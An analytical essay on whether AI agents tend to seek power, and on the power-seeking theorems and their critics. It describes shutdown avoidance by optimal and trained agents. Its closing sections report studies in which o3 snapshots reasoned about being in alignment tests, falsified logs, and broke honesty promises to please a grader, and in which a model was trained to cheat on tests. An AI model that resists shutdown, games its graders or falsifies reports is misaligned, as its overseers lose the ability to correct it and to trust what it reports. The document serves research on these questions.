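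The inference is strong in one direction only, because an unbounded solution does not give anyone a working system, as Shannon's estimate shows. MIRI's researchers accept this, and part of their work has tried to bring ideal reasoning closer to real computers. Logical induction, which they published in 2016, is a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Unlike AIXI, it could in principle run on a computer, but it would need an absurd amount of computation.

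The repeated game suggests a further limit to the method. Two players who want to cooperate for 100 rounds cannot do so in equilibrium if they are perfectly rational, but they easily can if they ignore a gain of 0.02 per round. Here unlimited computation creates the problem. A proposal may therefore fail for an ideal agent because the proposer misunderstands the problem, or because the ideal case is harder than the real one. Telling which requires examining agents slightly short of the ideal, which is more work than the unbounded analysis.

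### "Realism about rationality"

The best-known objection is that the limit of perfect intelligence is not helpful to study at all. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced that phrase in September 2018 for "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has a short formula, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things with it. Evolutionary fitness is just as central to biology, but biologists can't write down a simple formula for an animal's fitness, which depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is like fitness in this respect. He pointed out that human intelligence and neural networks, its closest artificial counterpart, are both messy.

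He later described the disagreement more precisely as being about how much we can learn about the AI systems that people worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. Some concepts stop making sense when extrapolated far enough. An organism of "perfect fitness" might live forever and have infinitely many offspring, but thinking about such an organism probably would not have led anyone to natural selection. Ngo made the same complaint about optimal policies in an exchange with Turner.

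Defenders have answered that a theory can be useful without predicting exactly what a particular system will do. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the computation they require grows with the size of the input, rarely identifies the best program for a task, but it can show engineers when no fast general method is likely to exist. A theory of ideal agents might similarly establish which guarantees are available and under what assumptions. The theory of natural selection also explains why overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, without needing a formula for fitness.

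The antibiotic example takes a single step from theory to conclusion, and the two sides disagree mainly about arguments that take many. Engineers can stack many layers of design on top of logic gates because a gate behaves almost exactly as described. With a looser theory, the error grows at every layer. Predicting the behaviour of a future neural network from a theorem about ideal agents requires a theory of how networks learn, which is itself incomplete. A critic can therefore accept that the theory of ideal agents is true and interesting but doubt that it supports conclusions so many steps removed from it.

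The dispute resumed in August 2025, when Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* defended the mathematical study of what agents are. He wrote that he finds it hard even to imagine how experiments would bear on his work. Powerful agents do not yet exist to experiment on, and he thinks researchers lack understanding more than data. He compared the field to the theory of computation, much of which people can work out by thinking once they have the concept of a computing machine.

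In the discussion below the post, an anonymous critic pointed out that humans are generally intelligent and somewhat agent-like, and that today's AI models are easy to experiment on. The critic asked why a theory of agency that doesn't apply to either should be expected to fit the first powerful AI systems. Nate Soares of MIRI himself expects those systems to be a messy collection of makeshift parts with no cleanly separated goal. The critic also argued that the theory of computation may be an unusually tidy case, and that even there we need experience to know when a result matters. For example, an algorithm's running time may grow slowly in theory but have constants so large that nobody can use the algorithm.

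Another participant objected that pure thought has a better record than this implies, citing Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing's machines and Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase information. The critic replied that physical ideas like these succeeded because scientists later tested them hard and threw out the ones that failed. The critic has the stronger point when ideal agents are used for prediction. The reply has less force against bounds and definitions, which can be worth having before there is anything to test.

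Ngo now holds a view close to the one he criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes agency as "scale-free", meaning that it follows the same principles in small agents and large ones. On this view, what social scientists learn about markets, societies and governments can help alignment researchers, who can help social scientists in return. If the same principles govern people, firms, states and AI systems, researchers can look for them in existing agents, all of which are far from an ideal limit.

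## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Stephen Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that an intelligent machine would try to keep running and gather resources whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. This claim is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, objected that the argument attributes human drives to machines. Turner and colleagues set out to study the question with mathematics instead of psychology. They fix an environment, consider all possible reward functions for it, and ask what the optimal policies for those functions have in common.

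### Visit distributions

The construction starts from an MDP without rewards, which consists of the states, the actions and the rule that determines the next state. Each policy is then described by its visit distribution, which lists the expected discounted number of time steps the agent spends in each state. The current step is not discounted.

For the robot in the three-room building, starting in room A with γ = 0.9, the three courses of action that mattered earlier look like this:

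| From room A, the robot… | Room A | Room B | Room C | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays in A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| goes to C and stays there | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| presses the off switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The value of a policy is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution multiplied by the reward for that state. With rewards of 1 for A and 2 for C, going to C is worth 1 + 16.2 = 17.2. (The earlier figure of 18 left out the reward for the present state and began discounting one step later: 16.2 ÷ 0.9 = 18.) F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from a state s, which are the agent's options there. Some options are never the single best choice. A robot that paces between B and C forever would always do at least as well by settling in whichever has the higher reward, so the theorems can ignore pacing.

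### The formula for power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s, γ) measures how well an agent can do from state s under one reward function R, so they average it over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

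Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A robot that is off receives the same reward forever, which averages 0.5, so its power is 0.5. A robot in any of the rooms can still reach all four states. As γ approaches 1, the delay in reaching the best state stops mattering, so the robot can collect the highest of the four rewards, which averages 0.8. Pressing the switch therefore lowers the robot's power from 0.8 to 0.5. In the paper's terms, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

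These figures depend on the distribution. If D contains only the reward function that gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state has the greatest possible power. A general claim that some states are more powerful than others therefore has to cover many distributions.

### Copies, and what "most" means

That claim rests on comparing the options available from different states. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if some relabeling of the states, made by swapping them in pairs, turns every visit distribution available from s′ into one available from s. The switched-off robot has a single option, 10 discounted visits to "off". Swapping the labels "off" and "A" turns this into 10 discounted visits to room A, which the robot in room A can achieve by staying put. Room A's options therefore include a copy of the off state's, along with many others.

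Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that result from shuffling which state gets which reward. A statement such as "s has more power than s′" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as the opposite statement is. They apply the same definition to distributions of reward functions.

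If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions, at every discount rate. The proof is that whenever a reward function favours s′, swapping its rewards along with the labels produces another member of the orbit that favours s. The swap never turns two members into the same one, so those that favour s′ can't be the majority. A second result covers actions. If two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the options after the first contain a copy of those after the second, then the first is optimal for most reward functions.

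In the paper's example, an agent starts at a point with three exits: a shutdown state, a room on the left and a room on the right. Each room has two inner states. The agent can stay in either state on the right indefinitely, but on the left it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after a single step. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, each inner state on the right has a power of 0.67, the left state where the agent can stay has 0.59, and shutdown has 0.5. Going right is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate.

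In this sense, "most" guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments when γ is below 1, because small differences in travel time spoil the match. Turner and colleagues therefore prove their results on shutdown for the limiting case in which γ reaches 1. The agent then maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so only where it ends up matters.

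### Shutdown and three other end states

In that limit, the robot in the three-room building can end up in room A, B or C or switched off, and it picks the outcome with the highest reward. If the rewards are independent and uniform, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal policy presses the switch for a quarter of reward functions and avoids it for the rest.

The orbit vote gives the same answer without assuming a distribution over reward functions. There are 12 different ways to assign the original rewards of 1, 2, 0 and 0 to the four places. The 2 falls on "off" in three of them, and in the other nine the robot stays on. More generally, if a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for A, B or C gives three other reward functions that make shutdown worse than some room.

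Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, turned this observation into a general bound. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then in every orbit at least n/(n + 1) of the members make the larger set at least as good. The 2021 version of the theorem guaranteed only half. With three copies, the bound is three-quarters, which is the exact figure for the robot. The bound is also three-quarters in the paper's own example, where the alternatives to shutdown are three places the agent can stay for good. If the agent can reach 500 times as many end states by staying on as by shutting down, the bound rises to 500/501.

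The robot's tendency to avoid shutdown depends on its discount factor, γ. If γ is close to 0, the robot looks only one step ahead and compares staying in A, moving to B and switching off, so shutdown is best for a third of reward functions. At γ = 0.9, shutdown is best for about 26% of them.

The counting argument applies equally to the other final states. For example, the optimal policy ends up somewhere other than room C for three-quarters of reward functions. But the robot can visit room C and leave again, whereas it can't leave the off state, so a policy that ends elsewhere must never enter it. By the same argument, Turner and colleagues conclude that in Pac-Man most reward functions make it optimal not to walk into a nearby ghost, because survival can lead to thousands of final screens and death leads to only one.

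It is also not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In one of the paper's environments, the first action keeps three end states within reach and the second keeps only two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first action leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The first action is a longer route to the two end states they share, so it is optimal only when the third end state is the best.

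### What the theorem assumes

Four assumptions do most of the work:

- The policy is exactly optimal. What happens to near-optimal and trained policies is a separate question, which the next section takes up.
- The agent sees the full state and its policy takes correct account of where every action leads. Turner and colleagues give an example in which this matters. From one state, two actions out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰ lead to two extra end states. The formula credits the agent with the power to reach them, but an agent that has to learn by trying actions would practically never find either.
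- Each shuffled reward function gets one vote. No training process picks a reward function by shuffling, and the paper says in a footnote that designers may be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others.
- The list of states is given. The theorem takes the modeller's division of the world into states as a fact about the environment.

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, but they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the inference from the theorem to such conclusions.

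### From avoiding shutdown to seeking control

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, begins by arguing that the case for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that power would help an agent reach its goals isn't enough. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

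He holds that the theorem supports a different premise, that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. This premise mostly helps answer the objection that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over. It leaves open the earlier question of whether any system would try to take over. He calls this premise shifting.

He considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to say that an agent that likes to keep its options open will take all the resources it can. But disempowering people may also close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and an agent may value open options without valuing them above everything else. The second is to say that the agent seeks power as the formula defines it. But power in that sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks it too.

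This objection is correct about the theorem, and "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concedes much of it. The paper acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The objection is less damaging to a more modest use of the result, as a reason to worry that a system might resist its operators' attempts to correct it. Such resistance would be a serious problem even if the system did not seek power over the rest of the world.

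### Dreamland

The second objection changes the environment. Suppose that pressing the off switch now leads to a network of harmless internal states instead of a single dead state. In each one, the agent does something like counting sheep. It can move between any two of these states in one step or stay where it is, but it can never leave the network, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem's way of counting, entering it is now optimal for most reward functions.

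In the three-room building, with k dream states and independent uniform rewards, the best of the k + 3 end states lies in Dreamland with probability k/(k + 3).

| Dream states behind the switch | Share of reward functions for which the optimal policy presses it |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 97 | 97% |

Thorstad considers two replies that defenders of the argument could give, and thinks both create problems for it. They can accept the count, but then engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling their systems about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would regard the dream states as much the same and value them equally. He finds this second reply sensible. If all the dream states share one reward, pressing the switch is again best for only a quarter of reward functions. But someone who gives this reply can no longer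 rely on a raw count of states, as the conclusion about shutdown did.

A defender can fairly object that Dreamland is a new environment with real, if trivial, choices, so the theorem correctly counts more options. But the difficulty remains when the modeller only describes the building in more detail. If the modeller divides each room into a hundred spots where the robot could stand, there are 300 ways to stay on and one way to be off, so the share that avoids shutdown rises from 75% to 99.7%, even though the robot and the building have not changed.

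The wide-network theorems had the same weakness. They assumed a particular output scaling, and that choice decided whether features froze or kept changing as the width grew. Here the modeller chooses which part of the environment to describe in detail. If the number of dream states grows, nearly every reward function favours switching off, but if the number of spots in the rooms grows, nearly every one favours staying on. The theorem is correct in both cases but doesn't show which one describes a real system.

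For neural networks, researchers settled the matter by measuring how much features change at practical widths. The corresponding measurement here would show which differences between outcomes affect a trained system's choices. If a system treats a hundred spots on the floor as equivalent, they should count as one outcome. A defender could also argue that nearly all the outcomes people want from machines, such as clean rooms and delivered parcels, require the machine to be running. This is a plausible reason to expect most useful goals to favour staying on, but it comes from knowledge of what people ask machines to do, not from the theorem.

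### Goals about outcomes and goals about actions

A related choice in the theorem is to attach rewards to states. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the tendency to seek power can reverse if rewards attach to actions instead. They imagine a moment in the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* when the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If goals concern the later situations that the player could reach, most goals favour climbing down, because a player that survives can reach so many situations. If goals rank the five actions, four out of five rankings put a deadly action first.

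Goals can also rank whole histories of what the agent does from start to finish. Suppose a simpler robot has three buttons, one of which switches it off, and presses one button at each of ten steps. In the formalism, an agent in a terminal state still selects actions, though they no longer have any effect. There are therefore 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and exactly a third of them begin with the off switch. If a goal ranks all sequences at random, the top-ranked one is equally likely to begin with any of the three buttons. Only 1,024 sequences never use the off switch, so about 98% of such goals favour shutting down at some point, and this share is even higher with a hundred steps.

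Such goals are peculiar, since they distinguish between sequences of presses on a control panel that no longer works. Turner and Tadepalli describe systems as less concerning "but also less practically useful" if their choices can be redirected only among actions and not among final outcomes. People mostly want machines that bring about outcomes, which is a good reason to think the version with states is the relevant one, though this is again a claim about which goals developers will try to instil. Some goals fall between the extremes and depend partly on outcomes and partly on how the agent gets there, such as completing a task without ever disobeying an instruction to stop. A reward function over the original states can't express that goal unless the modeller writes the relevant history into the state.

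### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the reward function it has, and that what it would do under a shuffled version is "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent in the paper's example that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent will shut itself down, even though it would do something else under most permutations of its values.

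The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have had one of them instead. He replies with an analogy in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A permutation can swap those two numbers, but that doesn't mean he nearly became someone who enjoys robbing old ladies. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, an intelligent system with some capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data is not just lucky to prefer its own shutdown to grievous harm.

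This is a decisive reason not to read "three in four" as a probability. The fraction would be a probability only if something chose reward functions without regard to which state gets which number. Turner and colleagues recognize this problem, noting that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to lead to power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information". They say designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that avoids the bad kind of power-seeking.

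The analogy is weaker as evidence that training will go well, because it starts from a person whose upbringing succeeded, and whether training succeeds in the same way is the point in dispute. Part of Thorstad's evidence elsewhere in the paper is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is slight evidence of what it would do if it had the option. The worry about shutdown also doesn't depend on permutations. Under the robot's original rewards, which its designers chose without considering survival, the optimal policy already never presses the switch, because the robot can earn nothing once it is off.

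### Random desires and more general notions of power

The theorem also depends on the framework of reinforcement learning, in which rewards for states are summed. Two philosophers have asked how much of the result holds without it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory and supposes that an agent's basic desires are picked at random. He finds that rational choice is still biased towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. According to Thorstad, he also finds a tendency to keep options open. But Gallow does not think these biases amount to a drive for power over people, which he thinks requires more substantial assumptions about what the agent wants. He also warns that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If power just means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, everyone has a use for it.

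In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by arguing that there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power. He replaces the MDP with a decision tree, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, before reaching a final outcome. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility. Tarsney assumes almost nothing about its utilities except that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely assignment of utilities.

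If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it improves on the other in every direction, as extra money might, practically every agent will choose it and accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney admits that this is elementary mathematics, but points out that it applies to survival, since an agent that survives can usually still do nothing. In real choices, one option rarely includes everything the other offers, so he also allows comparison after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner's theorem does, and a weaker version of the tendency still holds.

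He then proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes excellent and one terrible prefers the first option, which guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives one with probability 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option confers more power therefore depends on what kinds of goals are common, and we can't work that out from ignorance about agents' goals.

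Tarsney argues that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would appeal to most agents whatever they want, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a lot to seek it. So instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about future systems if they have a good chance of gaining such power, but it may predict little if they live in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He gives no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

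His definition also allows several agents to be powerful at once. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and are so deferential that any of them could change the order just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, and he leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others.

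## From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues proved their 2021 theorem for exactly optimal policies, which training a large neural network does not produce. The simplest fix is to assume the policy is slightly suboptimal and see how much of the conclusion still holds.

### Letting the policy lose a little

The figures below illustrate only the three-room robot example and are not a published result. As before, the discount rate is close to 1, the robot ends up in room A, B or C, or switched off, and each of these four end states has its own random reward between 0 and 1. A policy that is allowed to lose up to ε per step can settle in any end state whose reward is within ε of the best. It has to avoid shutdown only if some room's reward exceeds the off state's by more than ε.

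The best of the three rooms pays m with probability density 3m², and the off state pays less than m − ε with probability m − ε. Adding up the products for all m from ε to 1 gives the share of reward functions that force the robot to stay on:

3/4 × (1 − ε⁴) − ε × (1 − ε³)

| Permitted loss ε | Must stay on | Must switch off | May do either | Must stay on, with 1,000 other end states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
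| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 16% | 19% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2% | 72% | 50% |

For small ε the share falls by about ε, so the result weakens gradually, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a tiny tolerance could turn constant defection into constant cooperation. With 1,000 other end states, the best of them almost certainly has a reward close to 1, so switching off is acceptable only if the off state has a reward above about 0.9. That is true for a tenth of reward functions, and adding more end states doesn't change this fraction. The exact theorem's near-certainty in large environments therefore depends on near-exact optimization.

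In the "may do either" column, near-optimality doesn't determine what the robot does, so its behavior depends on which policy training happened to produce. Allowing randomized policies loosens the constraint further. A policy that presses the switch in one run out of ten loses at most 0.1 per step on average, whatever the rewards, so a tolerance of 0.1 always permits it.

As in the long but finite games, a small ε on the measured tasks doesn't rule out large losses elsewhere, such as in situations that never came up in training. An argument about trained systems therefore needs a condition that doesn't mention optimality.

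### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a condition on how decisions respond when the goal changes. The condition applies to any rule that takes a parameter, such as a list of utilities for the possible outcomes, and returns a probability for each outcome. Such a rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes A (for instance, "off") to another set B (for instance, "the three rooms") if some fixed rearrangement of the parameter's entries turns every parameter that makes A likelier than B into one that makes B likelier than A. It is retargetable n times over if n different rearrangements do this, every result is also an allowed parameter, and different rearrangements never produce the same result.

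The theorem then follows by the same kind of counting as for optimal policies: every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A. Nothing in this argument requires the rule to choose well. In the Pac-Man example, the player can die, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can fall on these three outcomes in six ways:

| Rule for choosing an outcome | Arrangements that favour survival | Arrangements that favour death | Even chances |
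|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with better outcomes exponentially likelier | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The same holds for an agent that samples a few outcomes and takes the best, for one that picks at random from the top fraction of its options, and for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

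In the minimizer's row, an agent that deliberately takes its worst outcome survives as often as one that takes its best, because the tendency comes from the number of ways to survive, not from competence at pursuing goals. Dropping optimality makes the theorem much broader but does not answer Thorstad's objections to counting outcomes and shuffling goals.

To apply the theorem to a trained system, one has to treat the whole training process as the rule, which takes a reward function and produces a distribution over trained policies. One must then show that whenever training on some reward function yields a policy that accepts shutdown, training on a rearranged version would yield one that avoids it. Turner and Tadepalli did this for a very simple learner that tries five actions repeatedly, estimates the reward from each and then takes the one with the highest estimate. For any given action,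 at least four times as many reward assignments favour the other four as favour that one.

Turner and Tadepalli gave only a partly formal argument about learning in *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, whichever items the designers reward. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will find a sword there. If it stays in the first room with the key, the key must have a higher reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that the same is true of impressive algorithms in general. On this account, greater capability strengthens the tendency because a capable learner can discover the outcomes counted in the theorem.

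Nobody has shown that a large language model meets the condition. Developers train these models on text, human ratings and graded tasks, and there is no list of rewards for final outcomes with entries that could be swapped.

### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) suggest swapping the entries that training leaves undetermined. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best available in each state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end are both compatible with training.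 When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state it has never visited. One action there shuts it down, and the others lead to states that are also new. Training did not constrain the reward for any of these outcomes, including being off. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another new state therefore gives another goal compatible with training.

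The next step is to show that the swap changes the decision. In this set-up, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for a lasting place repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, a place the agent reaches in one step and never leaves counts as 10 discounted visits. If shutdown is the better choice, its reward must be at least 10 times that place's reward, so after the swap the agent prefers to stay on. With n lasting places, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown or leave it indifferent.

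Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training, of a kind that a reward function can express.
- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set. Strictly speaking, there is no uniform distribution over an unlimited set of reward functions, but the argument only needs each goal to be as likely as its swapped versions.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
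- No reward is negative. If staying on could be unpleasant, a lasting place might be worse than a quick end.
- The discount factor is high. At γ = 0.4, a lasting place two steps away counts for only 0.67 visits, and the proof does not cover it.
- From the new state, the agent cannot get back to any state it visited in training.

They say the result shows that power-seeking incentives can be both probable in trained agents and predictive of what those agents do in new situations. How much it predicts depends heavily on how shutdown is modelled. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent can either shut down or move in one step to any of three states where it can stay indefinitely, and all rewards are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. If being off gives a reward at every step, as in the 2021 theorem, shutdown is best for one reward function in four. If it gives a reward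 only once, that reward has to be at least 100 times the best alternative's reward per step, and shutdown is best for about one reward function in four million.

The random draw is the weakest assumption. It implies that training has no bearing on anything the agent has not yet seen, but neural networks are useful because what they learn on some inputs carries over to others. The kernel in the wide-network theory measures this carry-over, and Krakovna and Kramar's argument in effect assumes it is zero between old states and new ones.

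Researchers trained neural networks on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on the remaining sums, so a function drawn at random from them would almost certainly fail too. The trained networks, however, solved sums they had not seen. Turner has since used this argument against claims that AI systems will scheme because there are more ways to scheme than not, and he includes his own two theorems among the counting arguments he considers irrelevant.

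The example doesn't show that the goals a network tends to learn are safe. A learning process that strongly favours some goals could favour ones that lead to avoiding shutdown or ones that don't, and counting the compatible goals doesn't show which. *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026) defends a version of instrumental convergence but says that Krakovna and Kramar's result replaces the idealization of optimality with one of training-compatibility. Clark regards it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost at all. Tarsney argues more generally that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment can give only limited support to claims about a wide range of goals and environments.

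### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

In an online exchange with Turner, Ngo had already objected to the focus on optimal policies. He asked what the optimal policy for a human would be. It would be the arrangement of neurons best for reproductive fitness, and a person with it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Nobody would use that ideal to predict or change how actual people behave.

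Turner replied that researchers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so they should know how that policy behaves even if training never reaches it. He argued that anyone whose safety proposal fails at the optimum but works along realistic training paths should have a strong explanation for the difference. He added that theorems about optimal behaviour are easier to prove than theorems about ε-optimal behaviour, and that it is better to start with a relaxed problem and then add the differences that matter than to refuse to study the relaxed problem.

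Ngo answered that almost none of the convergence proofs hold once a neural network replaces the table of values, a point Turner had partly conceded in a footnote. He also denied that we have to understand the optimal policy first. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the computer game *StarCraft*, but he could still be confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, would not take over the world.

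His central objection was that ideal intelligence and real intelligence are different phenomena. He considered AIXI to be brute-force search, which resembles intelligence only in the infinite limit. An optimal policy stored as a table is a cheat sheet rather than a skill, although the two look alike in very simple cases. For example, value iteration on the three-room robot computes the right table entry for every room, but nothing in it corresponds to learning one's way around an unfamiliar building.

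Turner's best reply doesn't need optimality. One can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will not let an amateur checkmate him in two moves, even without knowing how he will open the game. Similarly, if most goals are better served by staying on, and people can see this, a system more capable than people will see it too. This argument applies to any sufficiently competent system with goals about outcomes. Ngo's last point was that trained systems may not have such goals. The space of goals that networks learn may look nothing like the space of reward functions, and gradient descent may, for instance, be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. Training on almost any reward could then yield agents that score well and never resist shutdown.

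Turner disagreed at the time. He later wrote that Ngo had been very right and he had been very wrong, and that not listening had made his work far less useful. He still made the narrower claim that the power-seeking theorems have interesting implications for utilities an agent holds internally and uses for planning. On this view the theorems are still valid, but applying them to a trained network depends on finding such utilities inside it.

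### Is reward the target?

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer by its choices. A system trained to get pizza, for example, is a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses a reward with no pizza over a pizza with no reward, even if it has no explicit representation of reward. Turner expects that training mostly won't produce reward optimizers.

One objection is that some systems are built to aim at reward, such as programs that plan by computing expected reward, as value iteration does. Turner later conceded this by restricting his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. Another objection is that training searches for policies with high reward, whatever goals those policies end up with. This is true but compatible with the essay, which is about the finished policy.

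The objection that Turner himself finds strongest comes from biology: human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often care about something closely tied to their own reward signal. The lamp example supports the same objection. A lamp in one room can be separated from the intended goal by moving it, but every graded training task has a grader, so a policy of working out what the grader wants and doing it earns high reward in all of them. Selection for reward may also select for whatever reliably accompanies reward, and the grader's approval accompanies it at least as reliably as anything else.

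### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives evidence on this question from the training of a language model. OpenAI examined snapshots of o3, a 2025 model, during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming as a whole became more common on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, which also occurred in a test where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about constant.

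Safety training had uneven effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the late snapshot and the released model. In a test of whether the model falsifies logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing the reasoning down.

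Written reasoning of this kind doesn't establish that thoughts about the grader cause the behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested causation by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then uses the style its grader supposedly rewards more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a capable model might disbelieve an odd preference in its prompt, or recognize it as a test. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's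 leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of o3's capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on, while comparisons between other authorities changed little. If later snapshots were simply better at absorbing planted documents, all the comparisons should have grown. In another test, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish a task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an early snapshot. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

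This is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's prediction, since reinforcement learning made a large model's behaviour depend more on what it believed would earn reward. It does not show that the model ultimately wants reward, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or pursues it to protect some other aim, and their test can't distinguish the two. Their results cover coding environments and snapshots without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

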